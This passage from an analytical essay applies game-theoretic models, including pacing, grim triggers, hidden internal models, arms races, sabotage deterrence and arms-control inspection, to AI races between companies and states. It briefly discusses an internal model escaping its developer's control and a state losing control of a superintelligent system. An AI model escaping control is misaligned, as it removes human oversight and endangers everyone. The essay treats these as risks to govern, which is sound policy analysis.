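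### Why one company's slowdown fails

Suppose that the effective hazard is 0.9 and that B always races. If the two companies are level and A slows down, B becomes the frontier. A has fallen behind without reducing the danger.

A company that is ahead has more influence because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, A is at the threshold and B is 0.1 behind. If A paces at half speed while B races, B catches up after 0.2 periods, and nobody is in danger in the meantime. A's gain depends on what B does next. Fudenberg and Koh give the payoffs for a rival that always races, and we calculated the other slowdown payoff from their formulas.

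| | B paces once level | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| **A races** | 0.345 | 0.345 |

If A slows down against a rival that always races, it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead and ends up slightly worse off. Racing is therefore each company's best response to the other's plan to race, although both would prefer that they both pace.

However, A loses only about 1.5% of its value by slowing down if B turns out to be determined to race, because A can start racing again as soon as B draws level. If B is willing to pace, A gains about 7%. By our calculation, A should slow down if it thinks B is at least 17% likely to be willing to pace. Always racing remains an equilibrium because, in it, A is certain that B will race.

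Above the upper cutoff, A would slow down even without any hope of cooperation, because the safe interval is worth more than the lead. If the effective hazard is 1.5, for instance, racing is worth 0.286, while pacing until B catches up and then racing is worth 0.307. It is therefore no longer an equilibrium for both companies to always race.

The argument requires one company to have a lead it can give up, so it doesn't apply when the two companies are level. For that case, Fudenberg and Koh rely on a different mechanism. If A pauses, B decides how far the frontier goes, and B's own fear of disaster gives it a reason to wait for safety to advance. They use this to derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, provided that the discount rate is higher than the gain from a company's own progress and that safety advances at more than half of full speed. The limit can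 restrain the companies only when the danger is above the upper cutoff, because below it always racing is an equilibrium.

### Starting too late

Companies that would pace from the threshold may still refuse to pause if they are already well past it, because while they wait for safety to catch up, they remain in danger and their profits don't grow.

We calculate that at a constant hazard of 0.9, two companies that are level in the race would wait only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 periods, or 15 months if a period is ten years. If it would take longer, both would rather race until disaster. They would wait longer if the danger were greater, for up to 0.23 periods at a hazard of 1.5.

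A company with a large lead may also refuse to wait for its rival. With the same hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold would let a willing rival catch up if its lead was less than about 0.29. A leader farther ahead would race forever, because the benefits of joint pacing would come too late. This counts against the hope that a dominant company will use its lead to slow the industry down. In this model, the companies most likely to cooperate are close together and haven't yet gone far beyond what safety research can handle.

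### The threat of renewed racing

Suppose both companies are pacing at the threshold and A is tempted to speed up. If B would see A speed up and immediately race too, A would get the racing payoff of 0.345 instead of 0.40. A therefore keeps pacing, and so does B.

In the simplest version of this arrangement, which game theorists call a grim trigger, both companies pace until either departs from the agreed speed, and then both race forever. The threat is credible below the upper cutoff, where racing is the best response to a rival that races. It is also the harshest threat, since a company can always secure the racing payoff by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible if and only if both companies always value it at least as much as racing. The result holds for many kinds of profits besides those in the example.

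A grim trigger would be frightening in practice because a single misunderstanding would lead to certain disaster, though in the model nobody misreads a rival's speed. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a more forgiving equilibrium in which companies respond only to their current positions. If A slips a little ahead, A waits while B races to catch up, and then both go back to pacing. A could keep its lead only by racing forever, which it likes less than pacing, so it gains nothing lasting from a small breach.

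Cooperation between the companies does not guarantee safety. If they care enough about the future, they can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this is possible in the middle region if the hazard is constant and a company's own gain exceeds the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. For example, an own gain of 2, a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 satisfy this condition. Each company's profits then rise during its own turn by more than discounting and the hazard reduce them. Taking turns exposes everyone to a risk that pacing would avoid, so a regulator who saw two companies cooperating would still need to check whether they were pacing or taking turns to race.

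### Faster safety and more patience

Faster safety progress favors pacing because it lets the companies grow more quickly without risk, so they gain less by racing. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, pacing is possible when safety advances at 10% of full speed or more. Above 55%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Safety research can't always achieve this. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises with distance past it, faster safety research also keeps racing companies closer to the threshold, where the danger is small. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost full speed. With the profits and discount rate in their example, we calculate that racing remains an equilibrium whenever the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

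Patience helps when the worst danger comes late in the race. In the original example, where the hazard rises by 6.41 per unit of distance, the effective hazard is 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. Lowering the discount rate to 1.5 raises the effective hazard to about 1.26, which leaves only pacing, while raising the rate to 7 reduces it to about 0.47, which leaves only racing. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

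All this assumes that safety advances at a speed that everyone knows and nobody can change. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Companies that overestimated how fast safety was advancing would drift above the real threshold while believing they were pacing.

Progress on safety may also depend on how capable the frontier models are. Amodei argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, the threshold rises faster when there are more capable models to study, and the best time to slow down may come later than the game-theoretic model implies. But waiting could leave the companies too far past the threshold to be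 willing to pause.

### When the newest models are hidden

The threat of renewed racing works only if a company notices that its rival has sped up, and AI companies often have better models than the ones they have released. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 researchers interviewed for that paper who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and that OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5.

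Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that every advance stays hidden for a fixed lag and then goes on sale. A hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody. A company that cheats on pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival sees anything. By then it has a lead of

lag × (1 − safety speed),

and it keeps this lead for good, because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

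Fudenberg and Koh give a general formula for the value of cheating. Our own calculation applies it to a constant hazard of 0.9. We count from the day when the cheating developer's first extra progress goes on sale, because cheating can't affect profits before then.

At first, the models that the rival has on sale still improve at half speed, so the cheat's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. Once the rival's response reaches the market, they grow at a rate of 1. If the rival never responded, cheating would be worth 1 ÷ (3 − 1.5 + 0.9), or 0.4167. If it responded immediately, cheating would be worth 0.3448, the same as racing. A lag of L periods gives a value in between:

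value of cheating = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4 × L).

Pacing is worth 0.40, and cheating is worth the same when the lag is about 0.61 periods, so that is the longest tolerable lag. A company that cheated for that long would build a lead of 0.30, which would keep its profits about 36% higher than if its rival were level.

The tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger. We calculated the other rows of this table in the same way, except for the last, which is Fudenberg and Koh's general result.

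| Constant hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Longest tolerable lag (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Pacing is impossible at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.400 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | 0.400 | Any lag |

When the danger is only just high enough for pacing, even a short lag makes pacing fail. At a hazard of 1 or more, the lag doesn't matter, because a company wouldn't want to race ahead of a pacing rival even if it were never caught. Patience makes a longer lag tolerable, even though the hazard is constant, because the punishment for racing comes late. At a hazard of 0.9, halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the tolerable lag from 0.61 to 1.41 periods.

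Openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. When two companies are level, both racing is still an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard in this version of the model. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium here, one that doesn't take into account what a company would do with a lead.

The limit of 0.61 periods is hard to convert into months. If a period is ten years, the limit is about six years, far longer than the six months OpenAI held back GPT-4. If profits respond to progress ten times as quickly, a period is one year and the limit is about seven months, only a month or so longer than OpenAI's delay. But a one-year period also implies a discount rate of 300% a year, which would be extraordinary, and more patient companies could tolerate a longer lag. We therefore can't use the example to judge whether the delays at today's AI companies are short enough.

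Two of the assumptions about hidden models also seem doubtful for AI, and correcting them would have opposite effects on the temptation to cheat. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought that a company could use its internal models to speed up its research. A company that cheats might then build a larger lead than the formula allows. But an internal model could also escape its developer's control before release. Cheating would then be dangerous before it was profitable, which should make it less tempting. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to evaluators embedded in the company.

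The tolerable lag might also shrink over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it stays the same however long the companies have been pacing, because full speed never changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) studies two states that have paused development, and assumes that their computing power keeps growing in the meantime. A state that secretly resumes development can then advance faster the longer the pause has lasted.

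In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind. If it cheated on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it began cheating after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. A leader that took ten months to detect cheating and restart would do so before the follower caught up if the cheating began on the first day, but not if it began a year later.

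Renewed racing is the punishment here too. In Gan's illustrative numbers, complying is worth 2.5 to each state, cheating without being caught is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A state that discovers cheating would restart, because waiting while its rival advanced would be worth only 0.6. Cheating is worth no more than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But as the time for catching a cheat shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% requires more intensive and expensive monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than the states gain by cooperating. Halving its cost would extend that limit to almost 32 months.

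## How do these models apply to arms races between states?

Long before anyone modeled AI companies, political scientists asked why states that prefer peace arm against each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Neither side wants war, but each might strike because it fears the other is about to. Each also knows that the other has the same fear, which makes it more likely to strike.

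A similar fear can drive arms races between states. A state that arms for defense makes its neighbors less secure, because most weapons can also be used to attack. The neighbors arm in response, and everyone ends up worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis analyzed it in 1978 as a coordination problem, and blamed the failure to coordinate on leaders who don't understand the spiral they are in. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that even perfectly rational leaders can fail to coordinate.

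### How a few hawks can start a race

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds incurs a loss, but gains a small advantage if its rival doesn't build. A government that holds back while its rival builds suffers a large loss. The loss from building is political and moral as well as financial, so each government knows its own but not its rival's.

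As an invented example, suppose that the large loss is 10, the small advantage is 0.08, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. A government with a cost below 0.08 will build whatever its rival does. We can call such governments hawks, and they make up 1% of the total. Any other government has to guess. If it thinks its rival will build with probability p, it should build when its own cost is below

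0.08 × (1 − p) + 10 × p.

With a 1% chance of facing a hawk, this comes to about 0.18, and 2.2% of governments have costs that low. The chance that a rival builds is then 2.2%, so governments with costs of up to 0.30, or 3.8% of them, also build. The next steps bring the share to 5.7% and 8.0%, and the fourteenth brings it to 100%. Both governments can work this out before either has built anything, so an arms race is certain even though there is a 98% chance that neither is a hawk.

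The chain needs a steady supply of governments that are only slightly more reluctant than the last. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is the only equilibrium if, for every possible cost c,

share of governments with a cost of c or less × large loss ≥ c.

Suppose instead that 1% of governments are hawks and all the others have costs of at least 2. A government with a cost of 2 should build only if it thinks its rival is at least 19% likely to build, so a 1% chance of facing a hawk isn't enough to start the chain. There would still be an equilibrium in which both governments build, but there would also be one in which only hawks build. The chain also fails if everyone knows one government's cost and that cost isn't very low, because the other government then has little to fear.

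The governments in this model race even though each is 99% sure that its rival isn't a hawk. Distrust had a much weaker effect in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where ruin was certain only if each company thought its rival less than 9% likely to be willing to stop. The main reason for the difference is that Fudenberg and Koh allow only two types of company. All willing companies have the same payoffs, so fear can't spread from slightly less willing companies to more willing ones. Their companies can also stop later, after hearing that a rival has stopped, while the governments choose only once. If companies varied by degrees in their willingness to stop, the threshold might be higher than 9%.

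### When talk helps

Without what Baliga and Sjöström call a "World Court" to enforce it, a treaty not to build weapons doesn't bind the governments that sign it, and they give up nothing by signing. Every government wants its rival to disarm, so we might expect them all to make the same peaceful statements, and nobody to learn anything from them.

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk does carry information. The governments that talk like hawks fall between the most peaceful and the most warlike, and mainly want to match whatever their rival does. If both governments talk like hawks, neither builds. If one talks like a hawk and the other like a dove, both build. If both talk like doves, the peaceful ones hold back and the toughest ones, who were lying, build. A government in the middle group that talks like a hawk can be certain what its rival will do. Its hawkish talk also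 separates the middle group from the governments that talk like doves, which leaves a gap in the chain of fear.

We calculated how talk would change the outcome in the example. The toughest governments, with costs below about 1.1, make up 14% of the total, and the middle group, with costs between about 1.1 and 1.6, makes up 6%. With talk, there is a 65% chance that neither government builds, a 22% chance that only one builds, and a 13% chance that both do. If only one government in 10,000 were a hawk, the chance that neither builds would rise to 95%. Without talk, an arms race would be certain in both cases.

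Talk works only because almost all governments would rather not race, and it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a coordination problem, governments may ignore each other's messages, and then none of them has a reason to choose its messages carefully. Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples are also mixed. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain and Germany would both stop building battleships, but Germany responded aggressively and the race continued. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one, but he did not intend to keep his word. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty in 1963. The model can accommodate all three cases, but mostly because we already know their outcomes.

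### Is an AI race between states a prisoner's dilemma?

People often defend racing by arguing that if their own state doesn't build advanced AI, a rival will. This situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a state does better by racing even when its rival has stopped, as the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when that condition holds.

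In their model, exactly one of two states will develop AGI first. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster pace that neglects safety. The first state gets A, and the second gets a smaller payoff, B. States that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, while a state that keeps to the baseline against a faster rival wins with a probability of only x. If either state races, both suffer an expected harm of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

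(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and a coordination problem when c is larger. The left-hand side is what a state gains, on average, by racing alone.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a state that holds back while its rival races comes first 30% of the time. Racing alone then raises a state's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth an extra 0.2 × 60, or 12.

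| Payoff to a state | Harm of 5 | Harm of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 70 | 70 |
| It races alone | 77 | 62 |
| Both race | 65 | 50 |
| Only its rival races | 53 | 38 |

If the harm is 5, a state should race whatever its rival does, but if the harm is 20, it should race only if its rival does. However great the harm, a state should still race if its rival does, because the harm would be the same whether or not it joined in, just as the loss from a disaster cancels in Tan's model.

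Abraham and colleagues assume that both states agree about the danger. If one state put the harm at 20 and the other put it at 5, the second would race whatever the first did, and the first would then race too. Whether scientists agree on the size of the risk could therefore matter as much as the risk itself.

They also consider a contest that lasts for many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. If one state races, its rival can punish it by racing in every later round. We calculate that, at a harm of 5, this threat is enough to prevent a race as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 42%, assuming that ordinary AI progress in the meantime is worth the same at either pace. A round is the time a state takes to notice that its rival has sped up and respond. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, unless monitoring becomes faster. A second RAND study, *Equilibrium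 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also found that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states are in the coordination problem, which they call a "trust dilemma". They assume, as advocates of a US race do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that a racing state would then have to overcome three dangers in turn. Its rivals might attack to stop the project, it might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army, and the few people who did control the system might overthrow democracy at home. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and race only if it believes that others will.

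Whether this follows depends on how likely a state is to survive the dangers. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 0, a victory that survives all three dangers is worth 100, and failing at any of them is worth −100. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint if the overall chance of success is below 50%. If the three dangers are equally likely, a state needs about a 79% chance of surviving each one to reach 50% overall. A state that puts each risk at one in ten would still race. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so their argument shows that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit, but not that every well-informed state would prefer restraint.

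The political scientist James Fearon questions the belief that both sides of this debate share. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block a nuclear attack. If he is right, states have less to gain from winning the race and less reason to attack a rival that looks likely to win. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could be as dangerous as a justified one.

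### What happens when one state is ahead

In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states may race, match each other or pause, depending on how bad a disaster would be, but the result changes if one state has a lead. The table compares evenly matched states with a pair in which the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. We calculated the thresholds from the model's formulas, again assuming that the loser gets nothing and luck plays only a small part.

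| Harm from disaster ÷ value of winning | Evenly matched | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway. In the middle rows, the laggard takes advantage of this by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It is still safer than a race between the two, with a chance of disaster of about 6% instead of 15%. Once the harm is more than 3.6 times the value of winning, even the laggard would rather pause, so the states no longer need to trust each other to reach the safe outcome.

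A smaller gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs also helps. If the loser of an even contest got 30% of the winner's payoff, the two thresholds would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, and the government safety institutes that followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. This evidence shows growing concern, but the model depends on how that concern compares with the value states place on winning. A government might become much more worried about disaster and still race if it had come to value victory even more.

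### Threatening to sabotage the leader

States can also sabotage a rival's project, an option these models leave out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state will not simply allow a rival to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, with methods that range from hidden interference in training to missile strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

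Sabotage makes racing less attractive by making it less likely to succeed. In the example with a harm of 5 from Abraham and colleagues' model, racing alone was worth 77 and mutual restraint 70. Suppose that a state whose project is sabotaged wastes 10 and returns to the baseline pace, leaving it with 60. A state should then hold back if it thinks sabotage is more than 41% likely to succeed.

The threat of sabotage also has to be credible. A state whose rival races can always race too, which is worth 65. Sabotage that restores the baseline pace is worth 70, but it might start a war. If a war is worth −200, sabotage is better than racing only if the chance of war is below about 2%. With a harm of 20, the limit rises to about 7%. These figures come from an extension of Abraham and colleagues' model that is not in their work. A more dangerous technology makes the threat more believable, but the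 saboteur still has to be confident that the conflict won't escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures that would lower the chance of war, such as announcing in advance how a state would respond to each provocation and building data centers far from cities.

Critics doubt that the standoff would stay stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI projects might become so secure that covert sabotage stopped working, leaving states with only missiles to threaten each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side needs to see enough of the other's work to know when to act, and needs the means to stop it. It cites past sabotage of nuclear programs in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage dangerous projects, but the targets were either much weaker than the United States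 or China is today or already at war with the saboteurs.

Mueller discusses a further problem created by secrecy. Covert attacks are hard to trace, and a state can't deter them by threatening to retaliate if it doesn't know who attacked. An untraceable attack is also less likely to start a war, which makes it more tempting. The risk of such attacks may help restrain racing states, but each would also worry about attacks on harmless projects.

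Katzke and Futerman agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that a state trying to win would provoke its rivals into interfering. Katzke and Futerman see this as a danger of racing and a reason to negotiate, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely on it to keep the peace. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend instead that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster however fast the race goes.

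### Why inspection is so hard to agree on

States in a coordination problem need to know what their rivals are doing. In the Cold War "missile gap" described earlier, the Americans needed to count Soviet missiles to correct their mistake about Soviet strength. Talk could not have done this, because Khrushchev's boasts had encouraged the mistake.

States could try to avoid arms races by letting each other inspect, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) study why, using a model in which one state agrees not to arm and another monitors it. A deal is possible only if the monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain by attacking.

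The first requirement depends on how quickly a state could arm. Suppose that the deal is worth 20 to a state, that secretly arming costs 1, and that success would be worth 60. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding before anyone can react, its expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. The state loses the deal if it is caught or if it succeeds, since its new weapons then become obvious. To deter it, the total chance of losing the deal has to be at least 25%, which means catching about 17% of attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If the chance of quick success is 30%, the figure rises to 79%. (We have simplified Coe and Vaynman's formula by ignoring discounting.)

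Spying alone, if it caught half of these attempts, would be enough in the first case but not in the second, where the state would have to admit inspectors. If inspections good enough to catch 79% would also show the inspectors how to destroy its army, the state will refuse, and both states will arm although a deal would leave them better off. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

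They found the conflict in three very different settings, including Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had good reason to keep inspectors out of Saddam's palaces, but American officials took its refusal as evidence of hidden weapons.

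Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain feared they would discover how few military supplies it had.

Most arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered weapons that satellites could monitor without inspections on the ground. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception, because satellites could easily lose track of mobile launchers. American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere at any time, until their own government decided that it couldn't accept such inspections in return. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor would show whether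 a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases partly for their variety, so we can't use them to estimate how often the conflict prevents a deal. But the three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so they are hard to dismiss as oddities. The missile treaty is also encouraging, since it shows that better inspection methods can sometimes satisfy both requirements.

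Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that detection brings punishment. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. A rival that expected this would have little to fear from inspectors. Agreements can also collapse after years of successful monitoring. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, states had abandoned the intermediate-range missile treaty and two others before Russia, in 2023, suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

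Experts disagree about how hard it would be to inspect AI. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be relatively easy to verify because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that civilian and military AI are often identical and closely intertwined, so inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. The disagreement may be partly about what a treaty would limit. A ban on enormous training projects resembles the limits on battleships, while a ban on military uses of AI resembles the failed limits on aircraft.

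### How states differ from companies

Fudenberg and Koh note that their stopping model might also apply to states, but several differences would affect the result. The most obvious is that states have no authority above them to enforce an agreement. A government can hold two companies in its country to an agreement or impose one, which is enough to solve a prisoner's dilemma. States have to rely on punishments they carry out themselves, including some, such as sabotage, that would be crimes if a company tried them.

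The stakes also differ, since a company that falls behind loses profits while a state may fear for its survival. In the arms race example, the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival was 10. If it were only 6, we calculate that the chain of fear would draw in only about 4% of governments instead of all of them. But a government may also care about harm to its citizens that a company would ignore, which gives it a stronger reason to avoid disaster. Higher stakes therefore favor racing only if the fear of losing grows faster than the fear of the technology.

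Secrecy is probably the difference that governments can most easily change. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports much of what inspectors would learn, and riskier at military sites, where other secrets are nearby. If governments moved the most advanced AI projects into military facilities to protect them from spies and saboteurs, they would also make those projects harder for a rival to inspect.

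## Do AI developers fit the models' assumptions?

Most of the models describe a few similar developers who compete for a large prize, would all be harmed by a disaster, and can see and respond to what the others do. AI companies fit some of these assumptions much better than others. The table gives our judgment as of late 2026.

| Assumption | How well it fits | What changes where the fit is poor |
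|---|---|---|
| The rivals are few and similar | Well among American companies, less well between the United States and China | A state with a clear lead can afford more care |
| Coming first brings a decisive prize | Poorly so far, though nobody knows about AGI | Tan's developers have less reason to deploy first |
| A disaster ends every developer's profits | Only for the worst disasters | Fudenberg and Koh's companies continue for longer |
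| Rivals see each other's progress | Poorly | Stopping and pacing are harder to sustain |
| Rivals respond to each other | Well, at least in written policies | Models with a single choice leave out conditional restraint |

### How close are the rivals?

In a passage from November that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to stress how small the leads are. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also thinks the American lead is short, even though he wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the lead is far shorter than the many years it would take to make AI safe.

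In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a close contest is the worst case. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that luck makes a close contest less dangerous, because a company slightly ahead can't be sure of winning.

Many of the models have only two players, but more than two companies are in the race. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of at least three other American AI companies supported him. The exact number of companies may not matter much. In our simplified version of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, four companies would each spend 43% of their resources on speed, and five would each spend 44%. The figure never exceeds 50%, however many companies join.

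The gap between states is larger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state whose lead gives it an 88% chance of winning pauses once the harm from a disaster exceeds 1.4 times the value of winning. Evenly matched states might both race until the harm reaches 8.9 times that value. We don't know whether a lead of 6 to 12 months gives the United States close to an 88% chance of winning, so relying on the more hopeful result would be a mistake.

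Some Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model uses to turn inputs into outputs, so anyone can run a copy. If they continue, a capability that American companies keep behind safeguards could be freely available about a year later. A halt by the leading companies would then remove less of the danger, particularly of misuse, than Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model implies.

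### Does coming first bring a lasting advantage?

Tan assumes that the first developer to build AGI gets everything and the second almost nothing. He expects AGI to do mental work at almost no cost and to design better versions of itself, so the leader would pull ahead of its rivals in every field at once. He contrasts this with ordinary technology races, in which the first company gains some market share.

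So far, AI has looked more like an ordinary race. The leading companies are still only a few months apart, which would be unlikely if each new generation of models gave its developer lasting dominance. Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. If his account is accurate, the market is not yet winner-takes-all, since Anthropic has remained among the leaders.

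A smaller prize for leading weakens Tan's result considerably. In the earlier example, where deployment cost 10 and had a 50% chance of being safe, a state preferred leading to following once AGI was worth more than 20. That threshold rises to 33 if the follower gets a fifth of the value and to 100 if it gets two fifths. If the follower gets half, a state never prefers leading, however much AGI is worth.

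Tan could reply that today's market provides little evidence about AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for such AI. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if, for example, automated research doubled the rate of AI progress and seemed likely to speed it up further.

Suppose that a company with a three-month lead crosses this threshold and its rival follows three months later. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would once have made in six. Its lead in capability has doubled, but it is still only three months ahead. If both companies' speeds keep doubling in this way, the gap in capability doubles each time while the gap in time stays the same. Faster progress therefore makes a short lead more valuable, but how much this matters depends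 on whether the leader could do something irreversible in those three months.

That seems more likely in a contest between states than in one between companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, while countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. Fudenberg and Koh's contest for market share may therefore be the better model of companies, and Tan's of states. The two contests are hard to separate, though, because Amodei cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason for American companies not to pause.

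### Can competition make developers safer?

Most of the models treat competition as pressure to go faster or take less care. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but he thinks companies can also compete to be responsible, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

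We can add this effect to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each precaution lowers a developer's score. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety of 0.2. If better recruitment and sales restored half the score lost to each precaution, we calculate that the leader's safety would double to 0.4. If they restored 80%, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

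The evidence for such a large effect is thin, consisting mainly of Amodei's own observations about hiring. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, worries that applicants may praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which would mislead other companies about what attracted them. His more basic objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which induces others to join both races. He considers this a bad exchange because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

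Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the field. A race to the top could therefore make each company more careful while leaving everyone less time to learn how to make the technology safe.

### Would a disaster be everyone's loss?

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a 2023 statement, which Tan quotes, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They would suffer in such a disaster too, as the models assume. Signing a statement is easy, but it suggests that they understand the danger to themselves.

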